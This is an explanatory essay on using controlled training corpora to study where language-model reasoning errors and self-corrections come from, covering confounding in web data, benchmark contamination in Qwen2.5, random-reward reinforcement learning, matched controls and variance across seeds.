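# Using controlled training data to find out where language model errors come from and how they are corrected

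## What a causal claim about training data says

A language model is a program that learns to continue text. During training, it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large corpus and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token more probable. Everything the trained model does, including its mistakes, depends in some way on that corpus. It is hard to tell how, because most corpora are vast and largely unsorted samples of the web. Some researchers therefore control the training data by building or editing a corpus so that versions of it differ in a known way. They train a model on each version and compare the results. They hope to learn, among other things, where a model's errors come from and how it comes to correct them.

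*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes an example of text constructed to train models in self-correction. In it, Bruno wants to buy two and a half dozen pens. The worked solution correctly gives two dozen as 24, continues with "24 + 18 = 42 pens" and "Wait something doesn't feel right", then goes back over the sum. (The mistake was to add 18, which is a dozen and a half, instead of 6. The correct answer is 30.) Models also write such things without instruction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), even models with no advertised training in self-correction responded to inserted errors with phrases like "Wait a minute". If a model had produced Bruno's solution unaided, what could it mean to say that the training data explains it?

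It could mean that something in the corpus made 18 a likely continuation where 6 was right, which is a claim about the origin of the error. Someone might add that the model detected the error, meaning that once it had written 42, its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each prediction) carried the information that the step was wrong. This claim about error detection describes only the state of the model. A claim about error correction is that the model learned from something in the corpus to replace a wrong step with a right one, when it might otherwise have carried on to a wrong answer.

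Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Physics of Language Models* that evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. They trained models only on correct solutions to iGSM, a program-generated set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The models still made mistakes, most often by starting to compute a quantity before they had the values it depends on, so errors in the output do not require errors in the training data. To look for error detection, Ye and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Across all quantities in a problem, the probe predicted with 99% accuracy whether the model could compute a given quantity next. At steps where the model had just made a mistake, it detected the mistake only about 60% of the time, and this figure matters more because those are the steps where a detector is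 needed. Detecting errors also did not correct them. To do that, Ye and colleagues had to either delete the text back to an earlier point and sample again whenever the probe signalled an error, or pretrain on retry data, which are solutions where a wrong step is followed by its correction. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap on ordinary school problems. Simple probes reliably flagged likely errors, but prompting the model to recompute the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of the real errors.

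The word "wait" does not show that a model has corrected an error. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses of the word before the model's answer suddenly becomes probable, which tend to extend or reconsider the reasoning, from later uses, which mostly introduce a double check. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found mid-course shifts of the "wait" kind in about 6.31% of more than a million reasoning traces, and these shifts generally did not raise accuracy. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a version of the open model OLMo-3 wrote a revision marker soon after 37.8% of passages that contained no error. The markers still carried some information, and they separated faulty passages from sound ones better than before reinforcement learning (d′, a measure of separation on which zero means none, rose from 0.57 to 1.09). A study of correction therefore has to count wrong values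 that become right, which is also difficult. When a second model in the same study checked 50 value changes that an automatic detector had flagged, it confirmed five.

### The stages of training

"Training data" covers several kinds of data, because training has several stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token of a large corpus. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more selective mixture, often heavy in mathematics and code. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers. Updating every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many researchers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more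 probable. An answer might be rewarded for a correct final result, for example.

Any of these stages could encourage step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and any of them could have led to the "wait" in Bruno's sum. A claim about training data should therefore name the stage. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, using LoRA to approximate full fine-tuning with less compute. They scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference for "90% survival" over "10% mortality". Models with the same pretrained ancestor had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. This is good evidence about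 the influence of the pretrained model but weaker evidence about the influence of its pretraining corpus, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and exchanging the fine-tuning data does not separate the effects of those differences from the effects of the pretraining text.

Results also vary by chance. A seed is the random number that fixes a training run's initial weights, the order of its data, or both. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined fifty pretraining runs of the Pythia models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found highly consistent behaviour across seeds but also a few outlying runs. A finished model's answers also vary when they are sampled at random, so many studies report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures how often the model is right on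 a single try, while pass@k with a large k comes closer to measuring whether the model can produce a right answer at all.

### The effect of a data intervention

A data intervention is a deliberate change to the training corpus that leaves the rest of the training procedure as it was. Its effect is a difference between two averages:

effect = mean over s of Y(A(D₁, s)) − mean over s of Y(A(D₀, s))

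Here A is the training procedure, which covers everything except the text and the random seed, including the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rates and the length of training. D₁ is the changed corpus and D₀ is the comparison corpus. For Bruno's error, D₀ might be a collection of solved problems and D₁ the same collection with the problems about dozens replaced by others. The seed is s, so A(D₁, s) is one finished model, and Y maps a model to a number that measures its behaviour. The experiment tests a claim about the origin of errors if Y is the rate at which the model writes a wrong step, and a claim about correction if Y is the share of wrong steps that the model goes on to replace with right ones. A researcher can also use a probe's accuracy at wrong steps as Y, to study what in the corpus makes errors detectable.

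*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) provides numbers for the formula. Its D₀ is natural text alone, and its D₁ puts artificial strings of interleaved brackets before that text. The D₀ models, trained with three different seeds, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmark tasks. The D₁ models with the same seeds scored 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points higher, so the estimated effect is about 1.8 points. Comparing just one model from each corpus, trained with different seeds, could have given an estimate anywhere from 1.4 to 2.2 points. The conclusion would have held across that range, but it might not have if the effect were smaller.

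The ideal comparison would be between a trained model and the same model with a different training history, but each model has only one history. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines memorisation as the difference between how well a model predicts a text after training on it and how well it would have predicted the text without that training. Researchers can measure the first quantity but cannot observe the second, because the model that skipped the text does not exist. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It also arises in medicine, where nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it.

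A pair of training runs counts as a real experiment because the experimenter decides which run gets which corpus. Nothing about a model can affect whether it gets D₁, whereas in uncontrolled data, the cases with more of the supposed cause may differ in other ways as well. Both runs can also start from copies of the same initial weights, but if D₁ and D₀ contain different documents, the same seed no longer gives the same sequence of examples. Even an exact repetition can give different results. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) found this when rerunning parts of pretraining for the open model OLMo 2 from the same starting state, on the same data in the same order, and attributes the differences to noise from spreading the computation over many processors. The formula uses averages because of this variation, since a single pair of runs is an experiment with only one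 subject in each group.

Because the effect is an average, it describes a way of training and not any one model. Lesci and colleagues make this point about earlier measurements of memorisation, and *MAGIC* (2025) makes it about data attribution, the family of methods that estimate how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. Most of these methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. *MAGIC* proposes to fix the randomness so that only the data can vary. We can conclude from a positive effect that training in this manner on D₁ tends to produce more errors of a certain kind than training on D₀, but not that the 42 in Bruno's solution came from D₁, since a model trained on D₀ with the same seed might also have written 42.

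Training data can also change how much models vary from run to run without changing their average behavior much. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models that depends on the dataset. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. Similarly, a corpus might leave the average error rate unchanged but occasionally produce a very bad model. Researchers who report only the difference in means would miss this.

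### Corpus statistics and activations

Two other kinds of claim resemble a claim about the effect of a data intervention. The first is that a corpus statistic predicts a model's behaviour. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in" with Chicago, and Chicago may be the place that occurs most often near his name in the training text. This association does not show that the count produced the answer, because a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, can produce the same association even if the count has no effect. When a model correctly names a country's capital, for instance, the city's fame could be a confounder, because it makes the city's name appear often beside the country's and also increases the number of other texts from which the model could learn the fact. Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, can mislead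 in the same way.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to infer causal effects from counts in the training data without retraining a model. They drew a graph of the influences they thought relevant, adjusted for the confounders in it and estimated that such co-occurrences had an effect of 18.54 percentage points on the answers of BERT-base, an early language model. They acknowledge that the estimate holds only if the graph leaves out no confounder, which no test can establish. They also mention the classic alternative of retraining on an altered corpus, which they considered highly impractical at the time.

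Three years later, Nadkarni and colleagues did retrain, though only over short stretches. They took facts that OLMo 2 learned at a known point in pretraining. In the training data just before that point, they replaced the documents that contained both halves of a fact (0.5 to 4.7% of the documents), then trained again, five times per condition. Accuracy on those facts fell while accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the co-occurrences had an effect. But they were not the whole cause, because accuracy on those facts was still 30.7 to 66.5 points above what always guessing the most common answer would achieve. Learning disappeared only when Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either half, a much less targeted change that affected 17.3 to 43.7% of the documents. This fits the definition of an effect, which doesn't require the altered property to be the sole cause.

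The other kind of claim is that an internal activation produces the behaviour. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained model, and added it to the activations of a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama. The reasoning model then wrote "wait" and "hmm" more often, but Llama did not when they added the same direction to its activations. This is also an experiment, but it manipulates a finished model. It shows that fine-tuning changed how the model responds to a direction already present after pretraining, but it cannot show which property of the fine-tuning data caused the change or what in the pretraining corpus produced the direction.

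*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) makes all three kinds of claim. Tsui placed identical wrong answers either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own reply, a relative loss of accuracy that averaged 64.5%. For a corpus statistic, Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in fine-tuning datasets and found a median of zero per example in the ordinary ones, against 30 and 170 in two large sets generated by reasoning models. He also found a direction in the activations, tied to whose turn in the conversation the text belongs to, that controls whether correction occurs. The claim about data rests on LoRA fine-tuning with 5,306 examples of correction, which reduced the gap by 76.0%. Attributing that reduction to the corrections requires a comparison with equal fine-tuning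 on examples that lack them. Appending "Wait" to the faulty reply, without any training, reduced the gap by 89.3%, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. That ability came from some earlier part of their training, which neither the word counts nor the LoRA run examines.

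## How uncurated web text confounds the claims

Most of the text used in that earlier training is uncatalogued. A developer collects pages from the web, filters them by rough measures of quality and trains a model on trillions of tokens. A researcher who later studies the model usually cannot find out how many corrections, solved problems or wrong answers those pages contained. Guessing is riskier because many properties of web text vary together.

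### Properties that vary together

Pages with written corrections differ from other pages in subject, length and quality. On a mathematics forum, for example, people correct each other's calculations, and the same threads contain long worked solutions to the kinds of problem that benchmarks use. A model trained on many corrections has therefore probably trained on a lot of mathematics too, and it may solve more problems because of the mathematics alone.

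In a hypothetical set of twenty models, ten are trained on many written corrections and ten on few. Their accuracy on some test depends only on how much forum mathematics they were trained on. Models trained on a lot of it score 80%, and the rest score 50%. Eight of the ten models with many corrections were trained on a lot of forum mathematics, but only two of the other ten were.

| | Many corrections | Few corrections | Difference |
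|---|---|---|---|
| Much forum mathematics | 80% (8 models) | 80% (2 models) | 0 |
| Little forum mathematics | 50% (2 models) | 50% (8 models) | 0 |
| All models | 74% | 56% | 18 points |

Anyone who looks only at the bottom row will conclude that the corrections add 18 points, although they have no effect. The gap is the effect of the forum text multiplied by the difference in how often the two groups had it: (80 − 50) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 18. Collecting more models in the same proportions, even two thousand, would give the same 18 points with a smaller margin of error, which would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

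Comparing models within a row removes the gap, but only if somebody recorded which models had the forum text and each row contains both models with many corrections and models with few. If all ten models with many corrections had seen the forum text and none of the others had, the gap would be 30 points and there would be nothing to compare within a row. Statistical adjustment extends this comparison to many recorded properties at once, but it cannot account for a property that nobody recorded. An experimenter who decides which models get the corrections can instead give the forum text to five models in each group, and both groups then average 65%.

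### Leaked test items

Benchmark problems often appear on the web with their answers, so a model may have been trained on the problems used to test it. The best-studied case is Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, which usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They assigned the rewards by coin toss instead, and the model still improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in correctness-based rewards, gives the gain as 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with true rewards.

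Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had already memorized the answers. They first repeated the experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate on MATH-500 when it was rewarded at random, and also when it was rewarded for matching a wrong answer it often gave. The same rewards had little effect on the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or lowered it.

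Part of the gain only made up for a drop caused by the chat template, the fixed markup that surrounds a question in a conversation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not trained with one, and before any reinforcement learning it scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. Training on random rewards largely brought the model back to a score it could already reach without the template.

To test for contamination, Wu and colleagues cut each problem short and had the model complete it. A model that was not trained on a problem is very unlikely to produce the exact wording of the rest. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60% of the text.

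| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The two AIME rows are especially convincing because they come from the same American mathematics contest one year apart, and the 2025 problems appeared after Qwen2.5's release. Skill at mathematics would not explain why a model could complete the wording of one year's problems but none of the next year's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems with 40% of the text missing. Llama's score was 2.4%, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because Llama correctly answered only 1.6% of the complete problems under the same settings.

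Wu and colleagues then built problems that could not have leaked. Their generator, RandomCalculation, joins whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of one to twenty operations. The answers are often long decimals such as 8586.00036544592, which a model will almost never match exactly, so a right-or-wrong reward would nearly always be zero. They used a graded reward instead:

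r = 1 − ½ · min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the true one and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An exact answer earns a reward of 1, and the reward falls as the absolute and relative errors grow. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and held back 300 for testing, then did the same with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best of sixteen attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most a marginal gain on the five-step problems, which faded on the ten-step ones. When the model was rewarded for wrong answers, its performance collapsed.

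The completion rates show that Qwen2.5 had trained on much of MATH-500, so a higher score there is not by itself evidence of better reasoning. Why random rewards raised the score is harder to establish. Wu and colleagues argue that if Qwen's strength in mathematics were the reason, random rewards should also have worked on clean problems. But the clean problems in RandomCalculation also have long decimal answers and a graded correct reward, and Qwen is bad at them. If random rewards help only where a model already has the skill, they would fail on these problems too. Cleanliness and difficulty vary together here, much as corrections and forum text did among the twenty models.

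### Other explanations for the gains

Separating the two requires a task that is uncontaminated but within the model's ability. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the Operation problems from KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any truncated problem word for word. Training with random rewards still raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and the instruction-tuned Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%, so a model can gain from random rewards without leaked test items. Some of the gain again came from answer format. Rewarding only correct format raised Qwen's score by 10.0 points and Llama's by 8.4, nearly all of Llama's 8.8-point gain from random rewards.

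Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also reject contamination as the explanation. They used random rewards to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the run became unstable and accuracy dropped. This is poor evidence against contamination, because they report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama and the stronger model. Their failure to get similar gains from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that may also have been trained on the test, is more informative. If it was, leaked items are not sufficient for the gain.

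Chen and colleagues also cast doubt on the mechanism that Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed. That mechanism relies on clipping, a limit on how far one update can usefully raise or lower a token's probability. If a token has a probability of 0.85 and the limit allows a 20% increase, the ceiling is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore never restrains such tokens, and on this account random rewards keep strengthening them, including the tokens of memorised answers. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved when Chen and colleagues switched clipping off, and it sometimes got worse with clipping on.

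The best evidence for contamination comes from the model's activations. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared activations in Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training on spurious rewards. They found middle layers that appear to trigger the recall of stored answers, and they could raise or lower performance on the contaminated benchmarks by scaling certain neurons there. Llama showed no such pattern. Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as one of two contaminated benchmarks, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of its problems in the test above. They also found a small gain on LiveMathBench. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and they suggest that it had learned to present its solutions better. Recall, format and existing skill probably all contribute, but nobody has measured how much each one does,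 and Gupta and Joshi still call the cause an open question.

Researchers can test the role of leakage directly by adding the test items to one corpus and leaving them out of another. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) did this in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, then gave both kinds of model similar clean fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The leaked items raised scores at first, but the advantage shrank as pretraining continued and could be close to zero after another 25 billion tokens. The effect of a leak therefore depends on when in pretraining it occurs. In larger models, reinforcement learning also turned some of the leaked material into more general ability, which makes it hard to separate memory from skill in a score.

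When a contamination test finds no leaked test items, we can't conclude that the model's training data was clean. The 2025 paper *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* describes a Qwen model that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test items. At first, a standard detector separated leaked from clean items well (an AUROC of 91.49%, where 50% is chance). After 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the detector did little better than chance, while the model's scores had gone up.

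### Earlier exposure and undisclosed stages

Even if no test item has leaked, a model may have been trained on the skill under study, which Ye and colleagues give as a reason for training their models from scratch. The web may contain the same problem with different numbers, and a model that has memorised the template will appear to reason. Removing exact copies of the test does not remove these near copies. For example, *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) notes that the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 were trained on the training portion of MATH. MATH-500 comes from the test portion of MATH, so these models could have been trained on the same kind of problem even if no test items leaked.

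Choosing models with equal starting scores does not reliably control for earlier practice. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints (saved states from the same training run) of OLMo-2, each with 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems, and gave both the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards. The best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. If the two had come from different developers, a researcher could easily have credited the difference to their own added data.

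Mid-training makes such hidden differences more likely. Mao and colleagues repeated the coin-toss experiment at many points in OLMo-2's training, again on generated arithmetic problems. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, while correct rewards raised it by 79.5. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training on a curated mixture, about 0.1% of the text so far, the average gain from random rewards was 26.8 points. Someone who knew only the pretraining corpus could not explain this increase.

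The jump varied widely between runs and checkpoints. Four of the eight runs produced most of it, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. A researcher with one run from one checkpoint could have reported either a large gain or a loss. Mao and colleagues interpret the pattern as a stage of development in which the model can use knowledge it already has. Practice on similar problems in the new mixture could also explain it. Their comparison cannot separate the two explanations because mid-training changed the whole mixture at once.

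OLMo-2's developers say where each training stage begins and publish the data. However, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the leading open work on reinforcement learning builds on models whose developers disclose neither their pretraining nor their mid-training data. The Olmo 3 team therefore released reinforcement learning problems from which it had removed overlaps with both stages. This protects against repeated problems, but a model may still have practised the same skill before reinforcement learning begins.

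The same problem affects studies of correction. If a researcher fine-tunes a closed model on a few thousand corrected solutions and it starts to fix its mistakes, the examples may have taught it to do so, or they may have triggered a habit it learned in an undisclosed mid-training stage full of corrected solutions. The researcher can't tell which from the improvement alone, because it would be the same in both cases.

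### False statements that a model may copy

A language model can give a wrong answer by copying a mistake from its training text. If a model writes that two and a half dozen is 42, it may have miscalculated, or its corpus may contain a page with that mistake. The output looks the same in both cases, and searching a web corpus for the exact sentence will miss a page that makes the same mistake in other words. Ye and colleagues' models made errors even though they were trained only on correct solutions, so copying cannot explain every error.

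Careful selection reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of judgements on individual steps in mathematical solutions. A model fine-tuned on those judgements could learn to reject correct steps, and a researcher might then mistake an error copied from the labels for a failure to detect errors.

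A corpus with more corrections also tends to contain more errors, since every written correction needs a mistake to correct. If a model trained on such a corpus makes more mistakes and fixes more of them, researchers cannot tell from the number of corrections whether the errors or the corrections in the text caused each behavior.

### How common written corrections are

A model trained on web text may already have seen people make errors and correct them, because forum threads, transcripts of speech and published lists of errata often keep a mistake beside its correction. Many researchers would discount this exposure, conjecturing that authors delete their mistakes before they publish, so the model rarely sees such examples. That is plausible for textbooks and encyclopaedia articles, but less so for these other sources.

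Tsui found a median of zero words such as "wait" or "however" per example in ordinary fine-tuning datasets, which offers some support for the conjecture. But this means only that at least half of the examples had no such words, and nearly half could have had several. The people who compile these datasets also want finished answers, so the datasets are weak evidence about the rest of the web. The conjecture remains open for pretraining corpora.

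Counting words such as "however" in web text would not be enough to test the claim. "However" usually introduces a contrast rather than a correction, and many corrections use no marker at all, as when a second forum user simply posts the right sum. A useful count would include only cases where a right statement follows a wrong one and replaces it. People would have to check a sample by hand, because automatic detection is unreliable even in model output, as *Inherited, Not Invented* found.

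Even if corrections are rare, a model may have seen many of them. The largest Qwen corpora contain about 36 trillion tokens. If one token in a million belonged to a written correction, that would be 36 million tokens, or 360,000 corrections of 100 tokens each. Tsui's fine-tuning run used only 5,306 examples. A model may well learn less from corrections scattered through trillions of tokens than from the same number in a small dataset, but a low rate alone does not justify treating earlier exposure as zero.

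We also can't infer the number of corrections in the training data from a model's behavior. The self-correction ability that Tsui brought out by appending "Wait" could have come from written corrections or from indirect evidence, meaning text that helps a model learn a pattern without containing it. For example, solved problems teach a model what a right step looks like, which may be enough for it to replace a wrong one.

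The conjecture also concerns human authors, but models now write some of the training text. Tsui found that reasoning models often write words such as "wait". If a developer adds their output to mid-training, or a crawler collects it from the web, corrections may become common in a corpus whose human authors deleted nearly all of theirs. An estimate of how common corrections are, made from older web pages, would then be far too low for a model trained in 2026.

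## Choosing the comparison and the number of training runs

A researcher who trains models from scratch on controlled text knows what the models have seen. But two corpora that differ in one intended way usually differ in unintended ways too. To limit the unintended differences, the researcher has to decide what to change in the text, at which stage of training to change it, what to hold fixed and which outcome to measure.

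### What to change

Suppose the claim is that solved problems about dozens taught a model to write 18 where Bruno's sum needed 6. One arm (training condition) of the experiment uses the full corpus. The other could leave those problems out, include more of them or replace them with different problems. Removing them makes the corpus smaller, so the experimenter must either train for fewer updates or repeat the remaining text more often, and either choice could change the error rate. Removal also lowers the proportion of arithmetic in the corpus. Adding more of these problems has the opposite side effects. Replacing them keeps the corpus the same size, but any effect could come from either the new text or the loss of the old.

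Removing a matched random set of data from the control arm gives both arms the same side effects from the removal. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each sentence in a Wikipedia corpus helped a model with each of 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 most helpful sentences that did not contain the phenomenon itself, about 2.5% of the corpus. In the control arm, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequency. They then trained new models on the remaining sentences and tested on many sentence pairs whether the models preferred the grammatical one.

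One phenomenon was agreement across a relative clause, as in "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer". Models averaged 73.6% when trained on the full corpus, 76.5% when trained without the random sentences, and 64.2% when trained without the helpful sentences. The loss from removing the helpful sentences is therefore 12.3 points when measured against the random removal, but only 9.4 points when measured against the full corpus. For another phenomenon, using the random removal as the baseline reduced the estimate from 49.1 points to 44.4. Some of the gap between the full corpus and the random removal may be chance, but a comparison with the full corpus alone would have included that gap in the result.

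A control only accounts for the properties it matches. Sentences of equal length and word frequency can still differ in vocabulary, so Dai and colleagues also tried removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test items. For most phenomena, this did little more harm than random removal. In the dozens experiment, a good control would remove the same number of solved problems, matched for length and number of steps, but none about dozens.

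### Stage, fixed settings and outcome

Changing the text from the start of pretraining shows how the change affects a model that has learned nothing else. A change near the end takes less compute, because several arms can branch off one checkpoint, but it only shows the effect on a model that already has most of its training. If only one arm gets an additional stage, that arm also trains for longer. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and trained it further on an equal amount of retry data. To account for the extra training, they also pretrained a model on retry data alone for twice the usual length.

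The test, like the training procedure, has to be the same in both arms. Ye and colleagues discarded test problems that were too long for the model's training window, measuring length by the error-free solution. Counting inserted errors would have removed more of the long problems and made the test easier.

The outcome must also have room to change. On problems of the size they were trained on, Ye and colleagues' models scored between 99% and 100% with or without retry data, so only larger problems could show much difference. Scores can also be too low. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models the birth years of three people and said that three others were born in the same years. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, could only guess the second group's birth years. Comparing two such models on this test would show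 no difference even if one had been trained on a much better corpus.

Finally, the outcome measured must match the claim. Answers in iGSM are whole numbers from 0 to 22, so a model could guess correctly about once in 23 tries. Ye and colleagues therefore used a program to check every step of the solution. Accuracy on this check still does not measure error correction, because it also rises if a model makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

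### Equal tokens or equal problems

Inserted errors lengthen a solution, so an arm with errors cannot match an error-free arm in both tokens and problems. In Ye and colleagues' retry data, a program inserts a wrong step before a given step with probability r, the retry rate, and after each insertion it may insert another with the same probability. At least one insertion therefore occurs with probability r, at least two with probability r², and so on. The expected number of insertions per step is the sum of these probabilities:

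r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

The text contains an average of 0.25 wrong steps for every right one at a retry rate of r = 0.2, and one at r = 0.5. The average is that high at r = 0.5 even though half of the steps have no insertion before them.

The inserted steps are short because they break off before any calculation. If an insertion is 0.4 times as long as a full step, the average of 0.25 insertions per step at r = 0.2 makes solutions 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1.1 times as long. At r = 0.5, they are 1.4 times as long. With equal solution tokens, the retry arm gets 1/1.1, or about 91%, as many problems as the error-free arm at r = 0.2, and 1/1.4, or about 71%, at r = 0.5. The difference is smaller if problem statements are also counted, because they don't get longer. If a statement is as long as its error-free solution, the figures for the whole text are 95% and 83%.

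Training each model on the same number of tokens tests whether errors and corrections are worth including when the amount of training is fixed. Ye and colleagues made this comparison. Their model trained on retry data saw fewer problems, so extra practice cannot explain its higher accuracy. Lower accuracy would have been harder to interpret, because either the errors or the smaller number of problems could have caused it.

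Giving the arms the same problems instead tests whether corrections help a model that works through the same problems. The retry arm then trains on more tokens, so a gain could come from the extra training. A third arm can test for this by using the same problems and padding the solutions to the length of those in the retry arm, for example by writing some correct steps twice.

Training every arm on the same number of tokens can also make the error-free arm repeat problems sooner if the supply of problems is limited. Ye and colleagues avoided this by generating new problems throughout training. They also ran versions with masking, in which the model reads the wrong steps but is not trained to predict them. A masked arm learns from fewer tokens than it reads, so a study with masking should report both numbers.

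### Settings tuned for one arm

Experimenters choose some training settings, called hyperparameters, by trying several values. One is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The best rate for one corpus may be a poor one for another, so using the same rate in both arms can bias the comparison. Ye and colleagues trained every arm at the rate that worked best on error-free data. Any bias from this choice probably favoured the error-free arm, so it is unlikely to explain the retry arm's higher accuracy. If the retry arm had been less accurate, the learning rate could have been the reason.

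The bias is more likely to mislead when the experimenter tunes the new method but takes the baseline's settings from elsewhere. In a follow-up with larger models, Allen-Zhu trained every model at its own two or three best learning rates. The standard 8-billion-parameter model, with no new component, scored 2.5 points higher than a baseline that Nvidia had trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. A researcher who compared a new method with Nvidia's baseline could therefore have reported a 2.5-point gain even if the method had no effect.

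Tuning each arm removes this bias only if both arms get the same number of attempts, because more attempts give more chances for a lucky result. Even with equal attempts, reporting the best run can favor the arm whose results vary more. For each type of problem, Ye and colleagues reported the best accuracy among two seeds and two ways of generating the answer. The better of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. This cancels out if both arms vary equally, but if one arm has a standard deviation of 1 point and the other 3, reporting the better run gives the second an advantage of about 1.1 points. Reporting the mean over all seeds avoids this bias.

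### How much results vary between runs

In a short version of the 2025 paper, Allen-Zhu puts the differences between seeds at 2 to 4% or more, and those between architectures at only 1 to 2%. A researcher with one run per architecture could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better architecture. But these figures describe the benchmark accuracy of the same 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on web text, and may not hold for a synthetic task or for a change to the data. The 2 to 4% is also a difference between runs, not a standard deviation. Among eight runs, the gap between the best and the worst averages nearly three standard deviations, so a difference of 4 points could correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.4.

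Averages over many tasks vary less than scores on single tasks. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.1 points for an average over ten tasks, although scores on one of the tasks ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. The deviation would probably be larger across full runs, because the three models shared the first 90% of their training. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, where the seeds differed from the start, the average gain on the benchmark tasks was stable across seeds. But on BLiMP, the grammar test that Dai and colleagues also used, the estimated effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so its sign depended on the seed.

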